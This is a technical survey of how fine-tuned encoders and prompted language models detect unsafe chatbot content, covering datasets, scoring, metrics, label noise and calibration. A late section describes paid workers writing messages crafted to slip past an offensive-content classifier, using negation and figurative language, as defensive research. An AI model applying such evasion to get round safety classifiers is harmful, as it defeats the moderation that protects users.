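# Detecting unsafe content in dialogue: fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models compared

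## The task and the two kinds of detector

Companies that run chatbots screen conversations for content they forbid, such as sexual text, abuse, hate or encouragement of self-harm. One way is to train a small language model on labelled conversations so that it can score new text. Another is to use a large language model (LLM), the kind of system that powers chatbots. An operator describes the forbidden content in plain language and asks the LLM whether a text contains it. The LLM needs only these instructions, not labelled conversations, but it costs more to run than the small model and sometimes doesn't return a verdict.

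Suppose a user writes, "I applaud him for using violence to handle the situation," and the chatbot replies, "I agree, I would like to see this happen." A moderator could judge the user's message, the reply by itself, or the reply given the message. The user's message is unsafe under a policy against praising violence. The reply is safe by itself, since it could also be a response to plans for a new park, but it is unsafe given the message because it endorses violence.

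The exchange comes from DiaSafety, a dataset of about 11,000 message–reply pairs. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) compiled it in *On the Safety of Conversational Models* to study context-sensitive unsafety, which covers replies that are harmless alone but unsafe given what came before. Annotators first judged each reply with the user's message hidden, and only replies they considered safe went on to a second round, where the message was shown. A small model trained on the pairs scored 84.0 out of 100 when it read both message and reply, and 70.6 when it read only the reply. The reply-only score is as high as it is partly because some unsafe replies can be recognized without the message, such as medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, which the dataset counts as unsafe.

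A safe message can also receive an unsafe reply. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, give the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. They treat judging messages and judging replies as separate tasks because users mostly ask for things and chatbots mostly provide them. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) also has separate rules for each. A user's message must not contain forbidden content or try to obtain it. A reply must not contain such content, and the user's message serves only as context for judging the reply.

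### What counts as unsafe

NSFW, "not safe for work", mostly means sexually explicit text, but datasets differ in how broadly they define it. CensorChat, a collection of real role-play conversations with chatbots, has two versions with different definitions. For the first, *Facilitating NSFW Text Detection in Open-Domain Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Distillation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counted violence, profanity, hate speech and suggestive content as NSFW alongside explicit sexual language. For the second, *Facilitating Pornographic Text Detection for Open-Domain Dialogue Systems via Knowledge Distillation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted only pornographic text. About 22% of the items in the first version are labelled unsafe, against 12% in the second. The narrower definition probably accounts for some of the drop, though the second version also used more platforms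 and different labelling models. Research on image generators uses the term even more broadly. I2P, a set of prompts for such generators that supplied training data for *Seeing It Before It Happens* (2025), classes self-harm, harassment, shocking content and illegal activity as NSFW.

Unsafe content is the wider class and covers any text that a stated policy forbids in a conversation. What counts as unsafe therefore depends on the policy. ShieldGemma has six harm types, including separate ones for sexually explicit text, violence, profanity and hate, and it permits anatomical terms in medicine and sex education. Llama Guard also has six categories, but none for swearing. A user's message cursing about a missed train is therefore NSFW under the 2023 version of CensorChat, normal under the 2024 version, obscene under ShieldGemma, and acceptable under Llama Guard. Policies also differ in strictness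 within a category. When a user expresses an intent to self-harm, Llama Guard's guidelines count any reply that does not link to health resources as inappropriate, even if it is supportive.

Whether content is unsafe also depends on where the conversation takes place. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for moderation under changing rules, includes a user's question about pain during a sexual act. A general forum might forbid the question, but the example is set in a health forum whose rules permit sexual topics. A detector's score on any dataset therefore reflects both its skill and how closely the definition of unsafe it applies matches the annotators'.

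### The encoder classifier

Most of the small detectors are encoders, still modelled on the design that Devlin, Chang and colleagues set out in *BERT* (2018). The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters, and the larger has 340 million. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts.

To classify a reply in context, Qiu and colleagues first laid out the text as a marker for the user, the user's message, a separator, a marker for the chatbot, and the reply. The markers show who is speaking, and the separator shows where one speaker stops. BERT adds a classification token, CLS, at the start, which doesn't stand for any word. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and turns each into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the smaller BERT. Each vector is the sum of three parts, one for the token's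 identity, one for its position and one for the segment it belongs to.

The vectors pass through twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from the other tokens, and training determines the weights. An encoder mixes in both directions, so the vector for "agree" in the chatbot's reply takes in the praise of violence to its left, and the vectors for the user's words take in the agreement to their right. Text-generating models, or decoders, mix only from left to right, because they learn by predicting the next token and must not see it in advance. Before any training on unsafe content, BERT learns from books and Wikipedia by predicting a randomly hidden 15% of the tokens and by classifying whether one passage actually follows another.

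After the last layer, the classifier discards everything except the vector in the CLS position, which has by then mixed in the whole text. Call this vector $h$. One extra layer holds a list of 768 weights $w_c$ for each label $c$, and a softmax function turns the resulting values into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$\hat{y}_c = \frac{e^{w_c \cdot h}}{\sum_{k} e^{w_k \cdot h}}$$

With two labels, safe and unsafe, that layer adds just 1,536 weights to the 110 million. But the CLS vector means little before training on the task, as Devlin and colleagues note, so fine-tuning adjusts all the weights and not only the new ones. It does so by lowering the cross-entropy loss over the training set,

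$$L = -\sum_{d}\sum_{c} y_{dc}\,\ln \hat{y}_{dc}$$

where $d$ runs over the training texts, and $y_{dc}$ is 1 if text $d$ has label $c$ and 0 otherwise. Only the probability of the correct label counts. If an annotator marked a text unsafe and the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the model gives it 0.1, the loss is 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore pull hardest on the weights. For the 2023 CensorChat classifier, Qiu and colleagues ran through the training set five times in batches of 16 texts, and kept the version with the best accuracy on a separate validation set.

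The detector outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the service flags a text. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector picks the more likely label. A lower threshold catches more unsafe texts but also flags more safe ones. Changing the threshold requires no new training.

CensorChat's classifiers read at most 512 tokens, which is enough for one message and one reply but not for a long conversation. Newer encoders can read more. ModernBERT, which Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer*, reads up to 8,192 tokens at once and was trained on 2 trillion. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Ettin, a later member of the same family. They argue that encoders suit safety work because judging a text requires reading all of it but not writing anything, and an encoder reads the whole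 text in a single pass, in both directions. The argument for encoders' speed is strongest when the alternative is a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning. A decoder that answers with one word also needs only a single pass, and it can use everything before its answer, so most of its extra computation then comes from its size.

### The prompted model

A decoder takes a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A prompt arranges the text so that the next token is the verdict. It typically assigns a role, states the policy, supplies the text to be judged and fixes the form of the answer. Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a prompt of this kind in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* to test seven models on posts from the network Bluesky. The prompt assigns the model the role of social media moderator, gives Bluesky's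 own definition of rudeness, and asks for "yes" or "no". They switched from rudeness to threats by replacing one sentence, whereas an encoder would have needed a new training set. Qiu and colleagues judged a chatbot's reply in context by putting the user's message and the candidate reply into the prompt and asking whether the reply was NSFW given the dialogue.

A zero-shot prompt gives the model instructions but no examples. A few-shot prompt adds a few labelled examples. Llama Guard's version has two to four per category, some of them safe texts that look unsafe. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they affect only the current answer. They also take up room in the prompt. In *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023) used six or twelve examples, and could not fit 80 into the prompts of the models they tested.

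The simplest way to get a verdict is to let the model write its answer and search it for the expected word. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) points out the drawback: the result is a bare label, with no score on which to set a threshold. The alternative is to read the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" before it writes either. If $z$ is the raw value that the model computes for a token, then

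$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

This is the same softmax the encoder uses, applied to two vocabulary entries. Suppose the model gives "no" a probability of 0.60, "yes" 0.30, and all other tokens 0.10 together. The most likely written answer is "no", which doesn't show that "yes" had a probability of 0.30. The score is 0.30/0.90, or 0.33, so a cautious service with a threshold of 0.3 would flag the text, while one with a threshold of 0.5 would let it through. ShieldGemma's formula adds two settings, one that sharpens or flattens the scores and one that pulls them towards 0.5. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares the same kind of probability, for the words "safe" and "unsafe", with a sensitivity setting that each customer can change.

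The method needs access to the token probabilities, and it assumes that the first token carries the verdict. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this assumption fails. The model may open with a phrase like "I believe" and give the verdict later, or its first token may look like a label but serve only a grammatical purpose. Output prefilling addresses this by writing the beginning of the answer for the model, so that a label is the natural next token. In *My Answer is C* (2024), the first-token choice of one 2023 chat model, Llama 2 7B, differed from its written answer on 51.4% of a set of exam questions, partly because the model refused to answer. Safety prompts that ask for one word leave less room for this mismatch than exam questions do, but it is still worth checking for with each model and prompt.

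A score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a reliable probability. If scores are calibrated, about 80% of texts that score 0.8 are unsafe, but *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) stresses that softmax does not guarantee this. Uncalibrated scores can still rank texts well, and an operator can still find a good threshold by trying several on labelled examples. Scores with no spread are a worse problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1 for a detector that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, presumably because the reasoning had already determined the verdict. When the threshold was set to flag only 1% of safe texts, the detector kept about a tenth of its ability to catch unsafe ones. A version that gave the label directly had well-spread scores.

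An operator can also ask the model to write a risk score. *FlexGuard* (2026) describes a detector that grades risk from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose enforcement.

### Refusals and answers off format

An encoder always returns a number, but a prompted model may return something other than a permitted label, because nothing in the way it generates text restricts it to those words. In 2023, Qiu and colleagues gave ChatGPT 10,000 texts, and it returned no usable label for about 50 of them. One was the single word "yes", which ChatGPT reasonably called "undeterminable" for lack of context, although a detector has to choose a label.

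Some models do much worse. Dong and colleagues had to leave OpenAI's open-weight models GPT-oss 20B and 120B out of their benchmark because they gave no usable answer on 92% and 58% of the texts in one task. Most of the failures were empty responses. They also dropped Qwen3-4B, a small model that could not follow the required output format. Yet Chou and colleagues got a yes or no from GPT-oss 20B on all but 60 of the posts in their three Bluesky tests, and those 60 failed because the output exceeded a length limit. The two studies used different texts and prompts, so a refusal rate applies to a particular combination of model, prompt and texts. Some researchers try to prevent refusals through the prompt. The prompt in *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) tells the model not to use the phrase "I cannot".

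Refusals are also more common on the content a detector most needs to catch. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini blocked about 1.1% of all items but 4.8% of those from nudity-related searches, so the audit undercounts the content it was meant to measure. The problem persists with newer models. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), the provider's content filters cut off five of Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts as it graded other models' refusals.

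Researchers then have to decide what a missing answer means, and they have decided in incompatible ways:

- For the 2024 version of CensorChat, Qiu and colleagues left the label empty and asked ChatGPT repeatedly until it supplied one.
- Jeon and colleagues, who combine the votes of seven models, treat a missing vote as an abstention.
- Chou and colleagues count a block by the provider's content filter as a "yes", reasoning that the filter is looking for much the same thing. In the threat test, Microsoft's filter stopped 324 posts on their way to GPT-4o, so part of the result under that model's name belongs to the filter.
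- The scoring code in *TriEval* (2026) gives a text 0.1 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 if the model's answer contains no readable number. A text bad enough to make the model refuse would thus come out as nearly harmless.

How a researcher counts refusals can change the results. If a model flags 85 of 100 unsafe texts, passes 10 and refuses to classify 5, its detection rate is 90% when refusals count as flags, 85% when they count as passes, and 89% when the researcher excludes them.

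### Mixed forms

A plain encoder learns the policy only from its training labels, while a prompted model gets it only from the instruction. Several designs use both sources.

Soft prompting trains a few vectors that are placed before the input, where written instructions would go. The vectors don't correspond to actual words, and the large model itself stays frozen. Mozes and colleagues trained ten such vectors for Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model, a total of 81,920 trainable parameters per task. Training uses the same cross-entropy loss as the encoder, and the classification is based on the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". In their tests, 80 examples were often enough, so the method suits an organisation that has more examples than fit in a prompt but fewer than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

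Guard models are large language models fine-tuned for moderation. Inan and colleagues built Llama Guard from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 and labelled about 14,000 message–reply pairs to train and test it. The prompt still contains the policy, as a list of categories, and the model answers "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. To train it to follow the list, they sometimes deleted the violated categories from a training prompt and changed the correct answer to "safe". An operator can therefore drop or rewrite a category without retraining the model. The probability of the first token again serves as a score. ShieldGemma works similarly, with one question per harm type, and comes in sizes from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Guard models are much larger than BERT but much smaller than the leading chatbots, and whether they outperform encoders depends on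 the test.

The remaining combination uses the large model before deployment instead of during it. A teacher model labels a large set of conversations, and an encoder, the student, trains on these pseudo-labels as if people had written them. CensorChat's classifiers were built this way in 2023, when ChatGPT labelled about 72,000 training texts for a BERT model. The student needs only an encoder's compute to run, but the policy it learns is the teacher's interpretation of the prompt, including its errors. The encoder in *GLiGuard* (2026) shares a different feature with prompted models. It reads descriptions of the labels as part of its input, so an operator can choose among the tasks and labels it supports when running it.

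### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector has examined 1,000 replies, of which people have judged 100 to be unsafe.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, here 80 of 125, or 0.64. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of unsafe texts that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of safe texts that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 0.05. Some papers report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate, or 0.95. Accuracy, the share of all texts judged correctly, is 0.935, only slightly above the 0.90 that a detector would score if it never flagged anything.

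F1 combines precision and recall in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.64 \times 0.80}{0.64 + 0.80} = 0.71$$

Papers report different kinds of F1. The 0.71 is for the unsafe class. F1 for the safe class is 0.96, and the average of the two, called macro F1, is 0.84. Comparing one paper's macro F1 with another's unsafe-class F1 would therefore show a gap even if the detectors performed identically. Macro F1 hides the weaker result on the unsafe class here, but with many categories of harm it exposes weakness on rare ones. Dong and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.79 when every label counted equally and 0.54 when every category counted equally.

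Precision depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are truly unsafe, as well as on the detector. Here the base rate is 10%. If unsafe texts were rarer, a detector with the same recall and false positive rate would have lower precision.

Each of these figures applies to a single threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe text scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. If two unsafe texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsafe text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is a weak indicator of performance at the low false positive rates at which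 services operate, and it can't be calculated for a detector that returns only a word. Jeon and colleagues left it out of their main results because not every model in their comparison supplied a score.

Adjustable scores can also bias a comparison. The main results in *ShieldGemma* give the F1 at the best threshold for models that output probabilities, and the F1 at the only available setting for models that output labels. This favors the first group, because their thresholds are fitted to the test data.

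Kappa measures agreement between two labellers beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeller assigned the same number of each label at random. If the table compared two labellers, one would have marked 100 replies unsafe and the other 125. They would agree on 93.5% of the replies, but chance alone would give 0.10 × 0.125 + 0.90 × 0.875, or 80%. Kappa is therefore 0.135/0.20, or 0.68. This is Cohen's kappa; Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two labellers.

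Kappa matters because all the other figures are calculated as if the labels were correct. Kappa was only 0.37 among the people who labelled parts of DiaSafety. Jeon and colleagues found 0.23 among seven LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade another model's replies. Context makes agreement harder. When Qiu and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 label the same texts in 2023, kappa between the two was 0.74 for single utterances and 0.60 for replies in context.

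## What base rates and label errors imply

### Precision and the base rate

A detector's precision on a test set carries over to a live service only if unsafe texts are about as common in both. Consider $N$ texts with base rate $p$, and a detector with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$. The detector flags $prN$ unsafe texts and $(1-p)fN$ safe ones, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

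Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.10. Its accuracy is 90% however many texts are unsafe, but its precision falls as unsafe texts become rarer. If 400 of 1,000 texts are unsafe, it flags 360 unsafe texts and 60 safe ones, for a precision of 86%. If 100 are unsafe, it flags 90 unsafe texts and 90 safe ones, for a precision of 50%. If only 10 are unsafe, it flags 9 unsafe texts and 99 safe ones, for a precision of 8%.

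F1 falls with precision, but more for some detectors than for others. The table compares this detector, A, with detector B, which flags less often and has a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.02.

| Base rate | Precision of A | F1 of A | Precision of B | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

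A has the higher F1 at a base rate of 40%, and B has the higher F1 at 10% and 1%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) warns that researchers could exploit this by picking a base rate that favors their own classifier. F1 scores from test sets with different base rates therefore can't be compared directly. Even between the base rates of the two CensorChat versions, 22% and 12%, A's F1 would drop from 0.80 to 0.68.

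*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured the effect on financial data, where official records show which detections are real. Its detector treats each sudden jump in stock-index futures as a sign of an economic announcement. Precision was 91% on a set of dates where 82% had a real announcement, and 18% on a set where about 10% did. The formula predicted 17.7% for the latter set, whereas averaging the detector's precision on the two sets where announcements were most common would have predicted 95.5%.

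The formula works only if $r$ and $f$ stay the same across collections of text, and they may not. Many safety test sets include safe messages that resemble unsafe ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested the same models on seven safety datasets and found that even the more balanced models raised more false alarms on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, than on a set of user queries. A false positive rate measured on a set like XSTest is probably too high for ordinary chat.

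The base rate also affects estimates of how many texts are unsafe. A detector flags a share $f + (r-f)p$ of texts, so detector A flags 10.8% of a collection in which 1% are unsafe. An operator who knows $r$ and $f$ can recover the true share by subtracting $f$ from the flagged share and dividing by $r-f$. But as *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out, the false positive rate dominates the error when content is rare. If A's false positive rate were 0.095 but the operator used 0.10, the corrected estimate would be 0.4% instead of 1%.

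### Label errors in training

Let $q$ be the probability that a text is unsafe, given its wording. With perfect labels, the most accurate rule is to flag every text for which $q$ exceeds one half. Now suppose that the training labels come from a teacher with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, whose errors are otherwise random. The probability that the teacher labels the text unsafe is

$$\tilde{q} = rq + f(1-q) = f + (r-f)\,q$$

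A student with enough data and a flexible enough model learns $\tilde{q}$, not $q$, and flags the text when $\tilde{q}$ exceeds one half. Solving for $q$ gives the threshold that the student effectively applies:

$$q > \frac{\tfrac{1}{2} - f}{r - f}$$

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) proved this result in *Learning with Noisy Labels*. If errors are equally common in both classes, then $r = 1-f$, and the right-hand side is $(\tfrac{1}{2}-f)/(1-2f)$, which equals one half for any $f$ below one half. The best decision rule is then the same as with perfect labels. If a teacher mislabels a random 10% of texts, its student can be more than 90% accurate because random errors average out over many similar texts.

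When the teacher's error rates differ by class, the student's effective threshold on $q$ shifts. A lenient teacher with a recall of 0.70 and a false positive rate of 0.02 produces a student that flags a text only if $q$ exceeds 0.71. With a strict teacher, whose recall is 0.98 and false positive rate is 0.20, the student flags any text with $q$ above 0.38. An operator who knows the teacher's error rates can undo the shift by setting the student's threshold to $(r+f)/2$, the value of $\tilde{q}$ when $q = \tfrac{1}{2}$. This is 0.36 for the lenient teacher and 0.59 for the strict one. Natarajan and colleagues make the same correction during training by weighting the two kinds of mistake differently. They tune the weights by cross-validation, so they don't need to know the error rates.

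These results describe the best rule a student could learn, and a real student may fall short. If 40% of labels in each class are wrong, the teacher marks clearly unsafe texts unsafe 60% of the time and clearly safe texts unsafe 40% of the time, and the student needs many examples to detect such a small difference. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that deep networks reach the best rule when error rates are equal, but only as the amount of data grows without limit. Less flexible models may never reach it. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) cites a proof that some of them perform little better than random guessing even when errors are equally common in both classes.

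When the teacher is a language model, the assumption most likely to fail is that its errors are random within each class. Suppose the teacher marks nearly every medical question about sex as pornographic. Its false positive rate on those questions is close to 1, and the student cannot detect that the labels are wrong. More generally, the student averages out the teacher's errors on a recognizable kind of text if the teacher mislabels fewer than half of those texts, and copies the errors if it mislabels more than half.

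Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, tested both kinds of error. They fine-tuned a ModernBERT encoder for tasks such as choosing which department should handle a request, using 2,818 messages that a language model had written and labelled. They replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones.

| Wrong labels | How they were chosen | Encoder's accuracy |
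|---|---|---|
| None added | | 86.9% |
| 10% | At random | 86.7% |
| 20% | At random | 83.5% |
| 40% | At random | 78.1% |
| 20% | The option most easily confused with the right one | 79.4% |

With 40% random errors, the encoder was far more accurate than the labels it learned from, as the theory predicts. Errors that followed a pattern reduced accuracy more than twice as much as the same number of random ones. Each figure for corrupted labels comes from a single training run, and the 10% result is compatible with a loss of up to 1.7 points. Most of the tasks had at least three options, so random errors were spread over several wrong answers. With only "safe" and "unsafe", each example has just one possible wrong label, so 40% random errors would probably reduce accuracy more.

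Language models' labelling errors seem to fall between the two kinds. When Khan and Misri had a second model label the test messages, it disagreed with the original labels on 3.5% of them. In 16 of the 33 disagreements over which option to choose, it picked the easily confused option that Khan and Misri had used for their patterned errors.

### Label errors in testing

Suppose a detector is 95% accurate, the test labels are 90% accurate, and their errors are independent. The detector and the labels agree when both are right, on 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of texts, and when both are wrong, on 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. The detector therefore appears to be 86% accurate, and a perfect detector would score 90%. Independent errors also shrink the measured differences between detectors. A detector that is 90% accurate would score 82%, so the measured gap between it and the first detector would be four points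 instead of five.

Label errors can lower F1 more than accuracy when unsafe texts are rare. If 10% of texts are unsafe and the labels are wrong on 5% of each class, the labels mark 14% of texts as unsafe, and almost a third of those are actually safe. A perfect detector would have a measured recall of 0.68 and an F1 of 0.79.

Shared errors push the score up. If $e_d$ is the detector's error rate, $e_l$ is the labels' error rate, and $c$ is the share of texts on which both are wrong, then

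$$\text{measured accuracy} = 1 - e_d - e_l + 2c$$

Suppose the teacher that labelled the training data also labels 1,000 test texts and gets 100 of them wrong. A student trained on the teacher's labels repeats 80 of those errors and makes 20 of its own, so its true accuracy is 90%. It disagrees with the test labels only on the 20 errors it corrected and the 20 it added, so it scores 96%. A better detector, with 95% true accuracy and errors independent of the teacher's, would score 86% on the same test. A detector's measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy whenever it repeats more than half of the label errors.

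Using a different model to write the test labels reduces this problem but may not remove it. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and more accurate models had more errors in common. As a result, a model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Having several judges vote helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and graders of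 a different type, so a student that isn't a language model could still share errors with its judge.

A sample checked by people allows a correction. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the formula

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{measured accuracy} + s_0 - 1}{s_0 + s_1 - 1}$$

where $s_1$ is the share of the detector's correct verdicts that the judge accepts, and $s_0$ is the share of its wrong verdicts that the judge rejects. For the detector with independent errors, both are 0.90, and the formula turns 86% back into 95%. For the student, $s_1$ is 880/900, but $s_0$ is only 20/100, and with these values 96% becomes 90%. If a researcher used 0.90 for both, the student's corrected accuracy would be an impossible 107.5%. The rates therefore have to be measured separately for each detector, as Kim and colleagues also recommend. Few published scores include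 such a correction. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) notes that practitioners normally see only a model's accuracy against the original labels.

### Thresholds and calibration

A detector that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has a single operating point, meaning one recall and one false positive rate. If detector A worked this way and 1% of a service's texts were unsafe, 11 of every 12 flags would be false, and the operator could change that only by changing the prompt or the model. If the detector returned a score, the operator could raise the threshold. Reaching 50% precision at the same recall would require lowering the false positive rate from 10% to 0.9%. Recall at a false positive rate of about 1% is therefore often more informative than accuracy.

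Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured recall at a 1% false positive rate on nine safety test sets. They scored the open-weight model QwQ-32B in two ways, by the probabilities of its label tokens and by a confidence from 0 to 100 that it wrote out. The token probabilities caught 30.6% of unsafe texts and the written confidence 10.0%. Reasoning first made a fine-tuned Llama 3 model more accurate, but it reduced the recall from the model's token probabilities at the same false positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. In one example, a different version of the model gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end.

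The confidence scores that language models write also take few distinct values. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, found between 1 and 13 usable thresholds for each of 25 combinations of model and dataset. None of the datasets concerned safety. The scores mostly ranked texts well, but an operator might find no threshold that automated exactly 70% of decisions. Querying the model ten times per text and combining the results gave up to 282 thresholds.

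Calibration matters when an operator sets the threshold according to how bad each kind of mistake is. An operator who considers a missed unsafe text nine times as bad as a false alarm should flag every text whose probability of being unsafe is above 0.1, which works only with calibrated scores. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort verdicts into bins by the detector's confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of texts in each bin. A detector that is always 95% confident and right 80% of the time has an ECE of 15 points.

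Guard models tend to be overconfident. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine on public datasets, and the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4 points for users' messages and 11.4 for replies. Newer guard models still have the problem. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report an ECE of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 for their own model, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text.

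Hu found the same overconfidence in six prompted general-purpose models, all small or mid-sized and older than the current generation, with ECEs between 13 and 37 points. Four guard models were better calibrated and raised fewer false alarms, though several missed more unsafe texts of kinds their documented policies don't cover. Better calibration doesn't guarantee better detection, since OLMo-2-7B had nearly the lowest ECE of the six but missed 54% of unsafe texts. Hu could not calculate an ECE from token probabilities for GPT-5.4-mini because the provider hides them.

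Temperature scaling is a simple remedy. It divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant $T$, chosen on labelled examples:

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \ln\frac{p_{\text{unsafe}}}{1-p_{\text{unsafe}}}$$

With $T = 3$, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. One constant per model cut Hu's calibration errors by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed no verdict at a threshold of 0.5 and left the ranking of texts unchanged, so it can't fix a detector that ranks texts badly or add thresholds to one that has only a few.

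Some detectors rank texts well but perform poorly at the default threshold. In Lek and colleagues' tests on a set of chatbot replies, the smallest ShieldGemma model scored 0.91 on the area under the precision–recall curve, which covers all thresholds, but had an F1 of only 0.26 at a threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would probably have raised the F1 considerably.

A threshold or calibration that suits one collection may not suit another. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a guard model whose confidence threshold was set so that it classified at least 80% of development texts without review and passed the rest to a reviewer. Without special calibration training, it classified only 34% to 42% of the texts in three new test sets without review. A difference in base rates alone can make a calibration wrong. If half the texts in a calibration set are unsafe, a calibrated score of 0.9 means a 90% chance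 that a text is unsafe. On a service where 1% of texts are unsafe and the texts are otherwise similar, the same score means a chance of about 8%.

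## Fine-tuning on conversations labelled by people

A classifier or threshold that works on one collection of text may fail on another. In four studies published between 2019 and 2023, researchers had people label dialogue, fine-tuned an encoder on the labelled dialogue, and compared it with classifiers trained on other text, such as Wikipedia comments or social media posts. In each study, the encoder trained on dialogue scored about 20 F1 points higher. Newer models have passed these scores, but researchers still build on the designs. The meaning of the 20-point difference depends on how each dataset was made.

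### Training against attacks

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a BERT classifier trained on about 115,000 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. It scored an F1 of 83.4 on offensive comments. They then paid online workers to write messages that the classifier would label as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly chat with a stranger. After collecting 1,000 such messages, they retrained the classifier and started another round, in which both the original classifier and the latest one had to mislabel a message as safe for it to count. They ran three rounds. For comparison, they also collected 3,000 offensive messages from workers who wrote them without trying to get past a classifier.

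In samples of 100 messages from each group of workers, 13% of the ordinary messages contained profanity and none of the adversarial ones did. Adversarial messages were about twice as likely to contain negation (23% against 12%) and more often relied on figurative language or knowledge of the world. One included a phrase about snakes hiding in the grass, which has no offensive word in it.

Dinan and colleagues turned each collection into a classification task by adding nine safe messages for every offensive one. The safe messages came from small talk between paid workers, and two people checked each one. A fifth of the data went to validation and testing, which left 2,400 offensive messages of each kind for training. The table gives F1 on the offensive class.

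| Test messages | Trained on Wikipedia comments only | Ordinary messages added | Adversarial messages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Ordinary | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |

The zeros arise because a message counted only if the original classifier had missed it. The second row is a fairer measure of how much matching data helps, because nobody selected those messages for their difficulty. The first 800 ordinary offensive messages produced most of the gain, raising F1 from 68.1 to 83.3, and the next 1,600 raised it to 88.0.

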